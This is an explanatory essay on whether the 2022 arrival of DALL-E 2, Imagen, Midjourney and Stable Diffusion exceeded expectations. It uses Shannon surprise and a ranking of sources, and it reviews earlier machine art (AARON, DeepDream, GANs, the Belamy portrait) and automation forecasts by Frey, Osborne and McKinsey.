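# The 2022 leap in text-to-image generation and how far it exceeded earlier expectations

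## What happened in 2022 and how to tell whether it was a surprise

A text-to-image model is a computer program, trained on captioned pictures, that makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text* gives examples as short as "an apple" and as detailed as a sloth holding a small treasure chest with a golden glow coming out of it. Researchers had been building such programs since the mid-2010s, but the pictures were mostly small or muddled. Then DALL-E 2, Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion appeared between 6 April and 22 August 2022, and their pictures came close in quality to photographs and human illustration.

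People who look back on those 138 days often call them a surprise. That is a claim about what people believed beforehand, so the pictures alone can't show whether it is true. Checking it requires a clear account of what happened, a definition of surprise, and rules for deciding which sources to trust.

### Four systems in under five months

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, the successor to a cruder DALL-E of January 2021, on 6 April 2022. Hardly anyone could use it at first. OpenAI (2022) said the April preview was open to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* gives a limit of 400, but 200 of those were OpenAI's own employees, so the two figures probably agree. The rest included ten creatives and 165 "company friends", who included board members, a few Microsoft staff and employees' friends and family.

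OpenAI opened access to DALL·E 2 gradually. In May, it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). On 20 July, it moved to a paid beta, or public test version, began inviting a million people from the list, and gave users the right to sell the images they made. It removed the waitlist on 28 September (SiliconANGLE, 2022, *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator*).

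Google's Brain Team described Imagen in a paper in May but released no code or public demo, so outsiders could only read the paper and look at the samples. The project's web page, Google Research's *Imagen*, gives the reasons. The team worried about misuse. It had also trained the model partly on pictures scraped from the web, a collection known to contain pornography, racist slurs and stereotypes. In early checks, the team found that Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes about jobs.

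Midjourney came from an independent research lab of the same name, led by David Holz, who had co-founded the hand-tracking company Leap Motion. Its open beta began on 12 July. Vice reported that it started as a 24-hour test of whether the servers could handle the load and became a fully open service within two days. People typed prompts into a channel on Discord, a chat service, and a bot posted pictures in reply. The Decoder's *Midjourney* reported that users got 25 free prompts and could then pay $10 a month for 200 more, each producing four pictures. That works out to a little over a cent a picture, compared with about three cents for DALL-E 2 at the prices in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

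Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work on Stable Diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a startup, provided the computers for training, and two research groups, EleutherAI and LAION, gave support. Just over a thousand researchers got access in the middle of August, as ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported, and the public got access on 22 August. The public release included the code and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it draws. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* set out a licence that allowed commercial use and a memory requirement of 6.9 gigabytes, which a consumer graphics card could meet. The release also included a filter for unwanted pictures, which users could adjust. "They released the whole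 thing," wrote Willison (2022) a week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. Once people had copies on their own machines, no company could withdraw their access.

### GANs and diffusion models

Two technical terms come up often in this history. Both refer to ways of making pictures with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers.

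A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image generator against a second network. The generator produces pictures, and the second network receives a mixture of these and real ones and classifies each as generated or real. Training adjusts each network's parameters in response to the other's successes. If training goes well, the second network eventually can no longer distinguish the generated pictures from real ones.

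To train a diffusion model, programmers add varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, with the prompt influencing the result. DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all work this way. Midjourney had published nothing about its methods when Vice wrote about it.

Not all text-to-image models are diffusion models. A GAN can also take a prompt, and Parti, another Google system from 2022, used neither approach and assembled its pictures from a sequence of coded pieces. This distinction matters later because someone could have foreseen good pictures from prompts but expected the wrong technique to produce them.

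### Putting a number on surprise

Psychologists and neuroscientists have wanted a precise definition of surprise for a long time, and they have ended up with a lot of them. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18. The most useful one here is Shannon surprise, which comes from information theory: an outcome is surprising to the degree that a person gave it a low probability beforehand. If *p* is that probability, then

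surprise = −log₂(*p*)

and the unit is the bit.

Suppose that in March 2022 Anna gave a 50% chance to the statement "By the end of this year, anyone will be able to turn a sentence into a convincing picture," and Ben gave it 5%. When it came true, Anna's surprise was −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit, and Ben's was −log₂(0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits. One bit is the surprise of calling a coin toss and losing, so Ben's surprise falls between that of losing four tosses in a row and losing five. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Someone who was certain of the outcome has zero surprise, and someone who gave it no chance has infinite surprise, which is a reason not to take "never" in an interview too literally. If the speaker meant one chance in a thousand, the surprise is about 10 bits.

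*Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects that Shannon's measure uses "unlikely" as a stand-in for "unexpected", and the two can differ. Any exact sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, so it carries 20 bits, but it surprises nobody. We can avoid this problem by describing the event before looking at the outcome and by choosing something people cared about in advance. The wording of the description also matters a lot. If Ben had given his 5% to "a machine will draw exactly what I ask for", he would have had nothing to be surprised about, because Google admitted in 2022 that neither Imagen nor Parti could reliably draw ten apples when asked for ten.

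Some other definitions of surprise capture what Shannon's misses. Modirshanechi and colleagues give the example of a person who expects sun because of the weather forecast and opens the curtains on fresh snow. The surprise could be that the expectation was wrong, or that the forecast now deserves less trust. Measures of the second kind look at how far beliefs move after the event. Shannon's measure would give Ben the same 4.3 bits whether he dismissed DALL-E 2 as a lucky break or rethought everything he believed about machines. Simpler measures take a person's best guess and calculate how far off it was. For much of the historical record, this is the best we can do. If a writer named 2035 and gave no odds, we can say the guess was thirteen years off, but we can't convert that into bits without making up the odds.

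### Date, order and manner

Ben's 5% combines several beliefs. Perhaps he thought there was a 20% chance that some laboratory would have such a system by the end of the year and, if one did, a 25% chance that the public would get to use it. Multiplying these gives 5%, and his 4.3 bits of surprise would be the sum of 2.3 for the ability and 2 for the release. Carla also gave 5%, but she thought there was a 50% chance that the system would exist and, if it existed, a 10% chance that the public would get to use it. Her total is also 4.3 bits, but 3.3 of them come from the release and 1 from the ability.

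Surprise about the date is surprise that machines could do this by 2022, when one had expected it later or not at all. Surprise about the manner is surprise at how the ability reached people. It was cheap and available to anyone who signed up, and one system could be downloaded and kept. The two kinds of surprise are separate. If every developer had withheld its system from the public, as Google did with Imagen, the ability would have arrived on the same date, but almost nobody outside the laboratories would have used it.

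The order in which AI capabilities arrive can also surprise someone who predicted a date correctly. In *DALL•E 2*, a blog post published on launch day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalled a conventional wisdom that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and creative work perhaps "someday". It now looked to him as though the order would be reversed. Somebody who in 2015 expected driverless lorries by 2018 and good machine pictures by 2022 would not have been surprised by the pictures, but would have been surprised that they came before the lorries.

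Astonishment at the pictures does not show that they exceeded expectations, because people can be astonished by something they predicted, such as a solar eclipse. On the day of the announcement, Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported that OpenAI had "just revolutionized digital image making". That is good evidence that the pictures made a strong impression, but it does not show what odds Kahn would have given in March.

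Many people, probably most, had no expectation at all. They had never asked themselves whether a computer could paint a corgi on a beach, so they had no *p* to put into the formula. This makes them different from Ben, whose *p* was low, but the two cases are hard to tell apart in ordinary speech. For example, Altman said in 2023, "I certainly would not have predicted GPT-4 10 years ago" (GPT-4 being OpenAI's language model of that year). A person could say this after having considered the idea and thought it far-fetched, or without it ever having occurred to them.

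### Whose word to trust

The best evidence of what people expected is a statement about what machines could or would do, published before 6 April 2022, because its author could not have known how things would turn out. But few of these statements include a probability, and the ones people still quote tend to be those that proved spectacularly right or wrong. They also come from the minority of people who publish opinions about technology.

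Statements from the first weeks after the announcement rank below these. The people who made them had already seen the pictures, though they had had little time to forget what they thought in March. Some also had something to sell, or soon would. In the post announcing DALL-E 2's research launch, Altman called it a reminder that predictions about AI are very difficult. He also said he hoped for a product launch that summer, and a product is more exciting when it upends expectations.

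Later recollections are the weakest evidence, mainly because of hindsight bias: once people know how something turned out, they tend to believe they expected it more than they did. They easily recall the signs that pointed to the outcome and forget the others, and they can't set their knowledge of the outcome aside to check. Suppose Ben gave the event a 5% chance beforehand but, when asked in 2024, sincerely remembers giving it 30%. His surprise, calculated from that memory, would be 1.7 bits instead of 4.3. Surprise may also interfere with memory more directly. Modirshanechi and colleagues mention research predicting that a surprising moment can alter the memory of an earlier, similar one.

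Written records can also be wrong. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), as it now appears on the company's website, dates the DALL-E 2 preview to March 2022. An archived copy of the same post says April, and news reports from 6 April show that April is right.

Altman's case illustrates the ranking because an earlier dated statement supports his recollection, which is not true of most recollections. In October 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that creativity "has been easier for AI than people thought". *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quotes what he said at the same event in 2014, when he ran the startup fund Y Combinator. On work that needs judgment, creativity or empathy, he said, "we are nowhere near any computer system that is any good at this".

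Altman's 2014 remark is still a weaker match than the headline suggests. He was describing computers as they were in 2014, with a computer doctor as his example, and he named no year by which things might change. Someone could have agreed with all of it and still expected computers to make good pictures by 2022. His launch-day post is first-hand evidence of what he thought in April 2022, but its account of the conventional wisdom of "a decade ago" is a ten-year-old memory. Hindsight bias makes people more likely to believe they saw something coming, so his recollection of being wrong deserves somewhat more credit, at least as evidence of his own beliefs. To find out what other people thought, one has to read what they wrote at the time.

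## Machine art before diffusion models

Museums had been showing computer-made drawings since the 1970s, and in 2018 a computer-made portrait sold for more than $400,000. The idea of AI art was therefore familiar by 2020, but the term probably would not have made people think of typing a sentence and getting a picture back. The earlier systems were very different from DALL-E 2, and people did much more of the work.

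### AARON

The British painter Harold Cohen was already working by rules before he used a computer. In his 2007 essay *Forty-Five Years Later…*, he recalled the canvases he showed at the 1966 Venice Biennale. He had spattered them with paint to make a kind of terrain, then followed rules for how a line would move through it. In 1968 he went to teach in San Diego and learned to program. The Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* dates the idea for his drawing program, AARON, to the late 1960s and its early development at Stanford to 1973–75.

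AARON learned nothing from pictures, because it never received any. Cohen, in *What is an Image?*, written around 1979, describes a program of about 300 if-then rules, which he drew from his own knowledge of painting. They depended on three distinctions: figure and background, open and closed shapes, and inside and outside. One of them ran roughly like this:

> If this is the first stage of a new figure, and the last figure was open, and the drawing already has enough figures, and enough of those are open, and enough space is left, then make this figure closed.

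Further rules determined the details, partly at random. A closed loop had two sides 50% of the time and three sides 32% of the time. To draw a line, the program fixed a start and an end and set temporary targets between them. The pen veered towards each target but turned to the next before arriving, which made the line look freehand. A single line could take 20 or 30 rules, and no rule contained a plan of the finished drawing.

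In the late 1970s Cohen showed AARON at work in Kassel and Amsterdam to almost half a million museum-goers. Most visitors first assumed that the "real" artist had made the drawings in advance and fed them to the machine. Once they learned otherwise, they talked about the machine as if it were a human artist, and a rather witty one. They saw animals, fish and landscapes in the drawings, and one visitor recognised San Francisco's Twin Peaks, though AARON had no information about any of these. Cohen kept no formal records of the conversations and was relying on memory, but his account suggests that people were willing to credit a machine with artistry long before 2022.

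Recognisable subjects took much more programming. *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1994) gives a simplified rule for deciding whether an arm hides the body. If the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the left elbow, the elbow is closer than the shoulder, and the wrist is to the right of the left shoulder but no higher than the right one, then AARON must draw the arm before the torso. When a publisher wanted a cover for a book honouring the poet Jerome Rothenberg, Cohen spent almost two months on the structure of heads and faces before AARON could produce a likeness. But AARON got right what Cohen had described. The Yale Review points out that he had given it a rule that hands have five fingers, whereas systems that learn from photographs have often drawn too many.

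Cohen considered AARON less creative than his visitors believed it to be. Around 1979 he wrote that AARON "is not an artist" and only took over some of an artist's functions. In 1994 he said it did not prove that machines could think or be creative, but did prove that they could do some things people had assumed required thought. By 2007 he could leave it running overnight and wake up to a hundred original images, with better colour than he had ever managed. Yet AARON could not choose which ones to print, or build on its past work to move on to a new kind of art. In his 2010 Orcas Center lecture, *Driving the Creative Machine*, he said the creativity lay in the dialogue between program and programmer, which by then had gone on for decades.

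In his 2007 essay, Cohen also described a list he kept of things AARON couldn't do. Colouring had been on it for years before he found a way to program it. He doubted that the remaining items marked an absolute limit on computers, although he thought he might never find a way to remove them himself. He gave no date by which computers might overcome them.

### DeepDream

DeepDream began as a way of inspecting neural networks. Google's engineers had built networks that could recognise what was in a photograph, but they did not fully understand what the networks had learned. To find out, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka ran the recognition process in reverse, as described in *Inceptionism* (2015).

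A recognition network consists of layers, typically 10 to 30 of them. The early layers respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last ones to whole objects. In training, programmers keep the pictures fixed and adjust the network until it gives the right labels. DeepDream keeps the network fixed and adjusts the picture:

1. The user gives the network a picture, such as a photograph of clouds.
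2. The user picks a layer, and the program records what that layer responds to.
3. The program changes the picture's pixels slightly so that those responses become stronger.
4. It puts the changed picture back through the network and repeats the process.

If a patch of cloud looks slightly like a bird, the part of the network that responds to birds might respond with a strength of 0.1. A small change to the pixels raises this to 0.15 and makes the patch look more like a bird. After many rounds, a detailed bird appears in the sky. Strengthening the response of an early layer would have produced strokes and ornamental patterns instead. The network in Google's example had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so animals appeared everywhere.

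The engineers could also start from random noise and alter it to strengthen the network's response for a chosen label, such as "banana". This worked once they required the result to share some statistics with natural images, for instance correlation between neighbouring pixels. In a sense the user was asking for a picture by name, but could only use labels from the network's list. The results could be odd, and dumbbells came out with a muscular arm attached, perhaps because no training picture showed one without an arm.

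Mordvintsev and colleagues were surprised that a network trained only to tell pictures apart held much of the information needed to make them. They wondered whether such networks might become a tool for artists. Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream*. The code let people choose their own picture, the layers, the number of repetitions and how far to zoom in.

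The novelty faded quickly. Jason Bailey, who ran the digital-art blog Artnome, recalled in *The Truth Behind Christie's $432K AI Art Sale* (2018) that he thought his first results were better than Salvador Dalí, but was bored after about ten. He thought others had lost interest once they realised "even their grandmother can do it". The tool was free and fairly easy to use, and it led to a brief fashion. Someone who remembered this in 2020 could reasonably have expected the next such tool to be a brief fashion too.

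### Creative Adversarial Networks

The GAN, introduced in 2014, gave artists a way to make pictures that imitated a whole collection. A group led by Ahmed Elgammal at Rutgers University thought imitation was the wrong goal. *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes their version of the GAN, a Creative Adversarial Network trained on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, from the early Renaissance to pop art.

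An ordinary GAN rewards its generator when a second network classifies a generated picture as real. In the Rutgers version, the second network also classified each picture by style, and the generator received another reward for making the style hard to identify. That reward was highest when the network gave each of the 25 styles the same probability, 4%. A perfect imitation of an Impressionist landscape would therefore score well as art but badly on style. Together, the two rewards pushed the generator towards pictures that resembled art in general but belonged to no known movement. Most of the pictures it produced were abstract.

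The team recruited 18 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture at a time and said whether an artist or a computer had made it, and each picture received ten answers. There were 125 pictures from the new system and 100 from an ordinary GAN. The human works were 25 paintings by Abstract Expressionists and 25 works from Art Basel 2016, a leading fair for contemporary art. In a second experiment, viewers first answered five other questions, on topics such as novelty and complexity, and the ordinary GAN's pictures had a higher resolution. The percentages show how often viewers answered "artist".

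| Pictures | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% |

According to the paper's abstract, people "could not distinguish" the system's art from work by contemporary artists at top fairs. That fits the comparison with Art Basel, but in both experiments viewers judged Abstract Expressionist works to be human-made much more often than the system's. They also took most of the Art Basel works for computer-made in both, so they were not very good at recognizing human art. The system's score rose by 22 percentage points, with the same pictures, when the other questions came first, so it is an unreliable measure of how human a picture looks.

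The choice of human works also helped the system, which could not produce recognisable figures. Elgammal and colleagues therefore left out Art Basel works with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which might have revealed that a person made them. This made sense for a study of novelty in abstract art, but it meant that the test the system passed did not cover its main weakness.

A third experiment did surprise the researchers, who had predicted that 21 new viewers would find human art more intentional than the machine's. On a scale of 1 to 5, the machine's pictures averaged 3.3, the Abstract Expressionists 2.8 and the Art Basel works 2.5. The researchers were unsure what the higher scores meant and left open whether viewers were simply biased towards older styles.

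### The portrait of Edmond de Belamy

In October 2018 Christie's in New York auctioned a blurry portrait of a man in a dark coat, printed on canvas and set in a gold frame. Its makers were Obvious, a Paris collective of three 25-year-olds: Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier. The auction house's own article, Christie's *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, says they trained a GAN on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century. In place of a signature, the canvas carries part of the formula for training one:

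min<sub>G</sub> max<sub>D</sub> E<sub>x</sub>[log D(x)] + E<sub>z</sub>[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

D(x) is the second network's estimate of the probability that picture *x* is real, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from random numbers *z*, and E is an average. Training adjusts the second network to maximize the total and the generator to minimize it. If the second network gives real portraits 0.9 and generated ones 0.1, the total is about −0.21 (with natural logarithms). If the generator succeeds, the second network can't tell real portraits from generated ones and gives them all 0.5, so the total falls to −1.39.

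Using only portraits for training mattered a great deal. Elgammal and colleagues had trained the same type of GAN, a DCGAN, on paintings of every kind, and it produced no recognisable figures. Obvious's network produced a smudged but recognisable man. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey that Obvious had even removed paintings with two faces from the collection. The group then picked the results it liked and enlarged them with separate software.

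Christie's estimated that the Belamy portrait would sell for $7,000 to $10,000, though no auction house had sold such a work before. Carrigan (2018), in *Will the market for artificial intelligence art take off?*, reported that a collector had bought another Belamy portrait privately for €10,000. Eleven days before the auction, Bailey (2018) wrote in *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think* that he would be very surprised if the portrait fetched less than three times the estimate. After more than six minutes of bidding, it sold for $350,000, or $432,500 with the buyer's premium, according to Artnet News' *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations, Fetching $432,500*. The price before the premium, which auction estimates leave out, was 35 times the high estimate. Even Bailey, an enthusiast, had guessed much too low, though he misjudged what buyers would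 pay rather than what the technology could do.

#### Who had made it?

Christie's described the portrait as "not the product of a human mind". Obvious had encouraged this view with the slogan "creativity isn't only for humans", which Caselles-Dupré later called clumsy communication from a time when nobody was paying attention. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, told Bailey that people who make art with a GAN choose the pictures, design the network, train it and select from the output.

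In this case, one of those people was Barrat. The year before, he had posted code online for making portraits with a GAN, along with networks he had already trained. On the day of the sale, as Fortune (2018) reported, he asked on Twitter, "Am I crazy for thinking that they really just used my network". The artist Tom White ran Barrat's model and got pictures that looked almost exactly like Edmond. Another artist, Mario Klingemann, put Barrat's share of the work at two-thirds.

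Caselles-Dupré replied that Obvious had trained its own network with other public code, and had used Barrat's mostly to collect the portraits from the website WikiArt. White's test cannot show whether this is true, because two similar networks trained on the same portraits would produce similar faces. Barrat's open-source licence allowed others to reuse the code, so the quarrel was mainly about credit and manners. According to the London Review of Books, Caselles-Dupré had repeatedly asked Barrat for help and changes in late 2017 without mentioning a plan to sell the results.

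Barrat was less bothered about the credit than about the attention going to an "uninspired low-res GAN generation" when other artists were doing better work. Caselles-Dupré himself told Bailey that he knew of newer and much better GANs but could not afford the computing power to train them. The most famous AI picture of 2018 was therefore well behind that year's research, and anyone who judged the field by it would have underestimated what machines could already do.

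#### The market afterwards

Buyers did not keep paying such prices. In March 2019 Sotheby's in London sold Klingemann's *Memories of Passersby I*, an installation that generates an endless stream of imaginary portraits on two screens, for £40,000 with fees (about $51,000). Artnet News called the result an anticlimax. Alemoru (2019), in *AI artwork flops at auction, robot apocalypse not here yet*, concluded that it would be a while before AI could outdo artists. But the hammer price of £32,000 was within the estimate of £30,000 to £40,000 given in Art History News' *AI art (ctd.)* (2019). The work had flopped only in comparison with Edmond de Belamy, and its price was poor evidence of what machines would be able to draw.

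Art History News found it striking that the people selling these works kept relying on traditional Western portraiture, "the most conservative art form there is". The DCGAN results suggest a practical reason for this. Portraits resemble one another, and GANs work best with similar pictures.

### What "AI art" meant in 2020

Suppose someone in 2020 wanted to use one of these systems to make a picture of a corgi on a beach. With AARON, a programmer would first have had to write rules for the shape of a dog, which could take months. DeepDream could start from a photograph of a beach, but it might fill the sky with dogs, and the user could not ask for a single corgi by the water. Obvious could have collected thousands of corgi pictures and trained a new GAN, which would have made only corgis. Elgammal's system would have produced an abstract painting.

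So a reasonable observer would have thought of AI art as a specialised craft. An artist who could program, or adapt other people's code, set up a machine to make one kind of picture and selected the best results. The observer would naturally have expected better tools for such artists, with sharper and more varied pictures of the same kind, and GAN portraits were indeed improving fast. A single system that could draw almost anything for a person with no training was a much bigger step, and somebody who knew only these cases could fairly have put the odds of it as low as Ben's 5%.

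There were reasons to be less confident. Caselles-Dupré told Bailey in 2018 that GANs were making a really big leap every six months, and he expected new tools to create new artists. Researchers had also begun to generate pictures from captions, and the 2017 Rutgers paper cites GAN work of this kind from the year before. But the Rutgers researchers were looking for creativity and discussed this work only briefly. They argued that a GAN that took labels for styles or genres might produce a Renaissance or Cubist picture on request, but that this would not lead to anything creative.

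## The expectation that creative work would be automated last

Economists who studied automation also expected machines to be slow to take over creative work, but they reached this view by thinking about jobs. Their reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. Machines take over routine tasks first.
2. Creative tasks are the least routine.
3. So creative jobs will stay safe for longest.

In *Creativity vs. Robots* (2015), Hasan Bakhshi, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that creative jobs "tend to be non-routine and thus not susceptible to automation". Bakhshi worked at Nesta, a British innovation charity. Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, worked at Oxford.

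### Do machines take over routine tasks first?

"Routine" has a technical meaning here, from a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. A task is routine if it follows explicit rules that a programmer could write down. Working out a payroll is routine, but calming an angry customer is not.

The expectation made sense as long as programmers had to supply the rules. People can do many things without being able to explain how, such as recognising a friend's face, so programmers couldn't write rules for them. Even when someone could state the rules, the work was slow. Cohen needed almost two months to describe heads and faces for AARON.

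But machine learning had already weakened the premise by 2013. Autor and his co-authors had given driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as examples of tasks that were not routine. Ten years later, Frey and Osborne thought that engineers understood both well enough to automate many tasks of that kind. The change came from data. For instance, the United Nations publishes documents that experts have translated into six languages, so Google could compare its program's translations with theirs without anyone having to write down what makes a translation good.

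Frey and Osborne therefore gave up the premise. They argued that, with enough data, computers could take over almost any task, routine or not, unless it required perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence, which they called "bottlenecks". The sentence from 2015 is rather odd because it relies on the 2003 model, and two of the three people who wrote that sentence had already said the model would no longer predict what computers could do.

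### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

*The Future of Employment*, a working paper that Frey and Osborne published in September 2013, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The figure was widely repeated. In a submission to the REF, Britain's periodic assessment of university research, Oxford credited the paper with rekindling a worldwide debate.

Frey and Osborne's case for creative intelligence as a bottleneck starts from Margaret Boden's definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. They thought computers could easily produce something new, and mentioned AARON's thousands of drawings. Producing something valuable was harder, they argued, because a programmer would have to state human creative values clearly enough to encode them, and those values differ between cultures and change over time. They concluded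 that machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the next few decades.

Their argument is weak here because they had just explained how translation programs got around the same problem. Captioned pictures could serve as training examples for illustration, as the UN documents had for translation. DALL-E 2's programmers did not have to define a good picture, because the model learned from pictures that people had already made. Users could do the rest of the judging, for instance by keeping the best of Midjourney's four pictures. This is much easier to see now than it was in 2013, a year before the GAN was introduced.

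To turn the bottlenecks into numbers, Frey and Osborne did the following:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of 702 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They chose the occupations they felt surest about.
2. For every occupation they took nine ratings from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Three ratings covered perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity. Two covered creativity ("originality" and "fine arts"), and four covered social intelligence.
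3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations. It combined the nine ratings into a score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability, *P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f</sup>).
4. They used the model to calculate a probability for all 702.

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −3.1 gives about 4%. These are some of the results, with rank 1 as the occupation least open to automation:

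| Occupation | Rank out of 702 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia artists and animators | 68 | 1.5% |
| Fashion designers | 89 | 2.1% |
| Photographers | 91 | 2.1% |
| Art directors | 95 | 2.3% |
| Writers and authors | 123 | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including painters, sculptors and illustrators | 131 | 4.2% |
| Graphic designers | 161 | 8.2% |

The decimals suggest more precision than the method could provide. Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it against the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the test compared the model's output with their own labels, so a good score shows that they labelled jobs consistently, and the labels could still have been wrong.

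The 4.2% for fine artists and illustrators was the probability that machines could do every task in the occupation, over perhaps a decade or two. That has not happened, and DALL-E 2 could not sculpt or meet with clients. Shannon's formula gives 4.6 bits of surprise for a 4.2% event, but that figure therefore doesn't apply to the pictures of 2022. The pictures did not refute the estimate, but they undermined one of the main reasons for it, the belief that a programmer would first have to spell out what people value in a picture.

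The table also shows that "last" is too strong, since Frey and Osborne rated 130 occupations, including dentists, clergy and foresters, as safer than fine artists. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, factories and offices, then a slowdown, then a second wave that would depend on machines with creative and social intelligence. They placed artists in the second wave, along with nurses, teachers and chief executives.

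### Are creative jobs the least routine?

Bakhshi and his co-authors used much the same method to measure how creative each occupation was. They trained a model on O*NET data to tell apart 59 occupations that matched the British government's list of creative jobs and 61 that they judged not to be creative. By this measure, 21% of American workers and 24% of British workers had highly creative jobs. They then looked up the 2013 probabilities of automation for American jobs, and similar ones for Britain. About 86% of the highly creative workers in the US and 87% in the UK were at low or no risk, and none were at high risk.

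Bakhshi and colleagues took this as support for the idea that creativity is a bottleneck to automation, but the support is weak because the 2013 probabilities were partly based on that idea. Frey and Osborne had picked "originality" and "fine arts" as two of their nine ratings because they expected creative jobs to resist automation. Jobs that scored high on those ratings were then classed as safe in 2013 and as creative in 2015, so the two results were bound to agree to some extent.

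They gave three reasons why creative jobs should be hard to automate: robots would struggle to move around cluttered artists' studios and film sets, creative value is hard to quantify, and creative people often work in teams, which takes social skill. A text-to-image model avoids the first and third problems because it needs no studio or colleagues to produce an image file.

But a creative job contains many tasks, and some may take less creativity than others. Suppose an illustrator agrees a brief with a publisher on Monday, sketches ideas on Tuesday, and spends the rest of the week painting a fox in a style the publisher already likes. Painting the fox takes years of training, but it may not take much originality. Nobody could write down all the rules for it, so it isn't routine in the 2003 sense. Frey and Osborne thought machines could learn this sort of task from data, even though it was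 part of a job they classed as creative.

Bakhshi and colleagues warned that work people consider creative today may not seem so tomorrow, and that nothing about technology's effect on jobs was inevitable. They also expected machines to take on some creative work fairly soon. They gave the example of craft, where cheaper robots with good eyesight and nimble hands might take over some of the making, but did not include image generation among their examples.

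### McKinsey's dates

The consulting firm McKinsey produced estimates with years attached, which makes them easier to check. A McKinsey report of 2017, quoted by Balslev, described creativity, along with social and emotional capabilities, as "most resistant to machine-based competition". That year, the firm also estimated when technology would match an average worker at various capabilities. It repeated the exercise in 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT, and put both sets of estimates in one chart. McKinsey gives these approximate years in a written description of it:

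| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 |
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 |

In six years, the estimate for creativity moved 25 years earlier. But the chart shows ranges, and the years in the table are probably the latest in each range. For understanding language, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* gives 2027 as the earliest year in the old estimate, while the table gives 2055. If the range for creativity was similarly wide, the 2017 estimate allowed for a date well before 2048, and the change was less surprising than a 25-year shift suggests.

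The last row shows that in 2017 McKinsey treated "generating novel patterns and categories" as a separate ability from creativity, and expected it by about 2023. A program that draws a sloth with a treasure chest could fairly go under either heading. If it counts as creativity, McKinsey's date was 26 years too late, but if it counts as generating novel patterns, McKinsey was right to within a year. The same system could therefore look like a surprise or like progress on schedule, depending on which category a forecaster had chosen.

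The 2023 column is less useful as evidence about image generation. McKinsey wrote "around 2023" in 2023, so it was assessing what machines could already do, and it considered language models as well as image generators.

Creativity did not come last in 2017 either, as two abilities in the table have later dates. Both involve dealing with people. Frey and Osborne had also grouped creative intelligence with social intelligence, and Altman's 2014 remark put creativity between judgment and empathy on a list of things computers were nowhere near doing well. Jones quotes the sentence before it, in which Altman described an "optimistic view" that "computers and humans are very good at very different things". Grouping creative with social abilities suits whole jobs, because an art director needs both taste and tact, but it was a poor guide to what a program could do, since a program can paint a fox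 without empathy.

### *AI and the Arts*

*AI and the Arts*, by Ploin, Eynon and colleagues including Osborne, concluded from 14 interviews that machine learning would change how artists work but would not replace them. Oxford announced the report on 2 March 2022, five weeks before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. The headline of the announcement, Oxford Sparks' *Art for our sake* (2022), was that artists "cannot be replaced by machines".

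The study dated from 2019, which made its timing worse than it looks. It examined how machine learning changed the way artists work, how artists compared human and machine creativity, and how the two might complement each other. The researchers spoke to artists who used machine learning and to curators and researchers in the field, including Robbie Barrat, whose code Obvious had borrowed, and Jason Bailey of Artnome. The participants knew the technology of the GAN period very well. Many called it a "step change" from earlier tools, but they also saw similarities with the computer art of the 1960s and 1970s.

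For the report's cover, somebody typed its title into WOMBO Dream, a newer kind of tool that generates images from text online, and the illustrator Alexandra Francis used one of the results as a starting point for her own picture. She described the generated image as blurred, and said she could see a mystical landscape in it. It helped her decide on composition and colours, which she found one of the hardest parts of the job, and she was keen to use such tools again. Five weeks before DALL-E 2, an illustrator was already getting ideas from a text-to-image generator, though the image was too blurred to pass for a finished cover.

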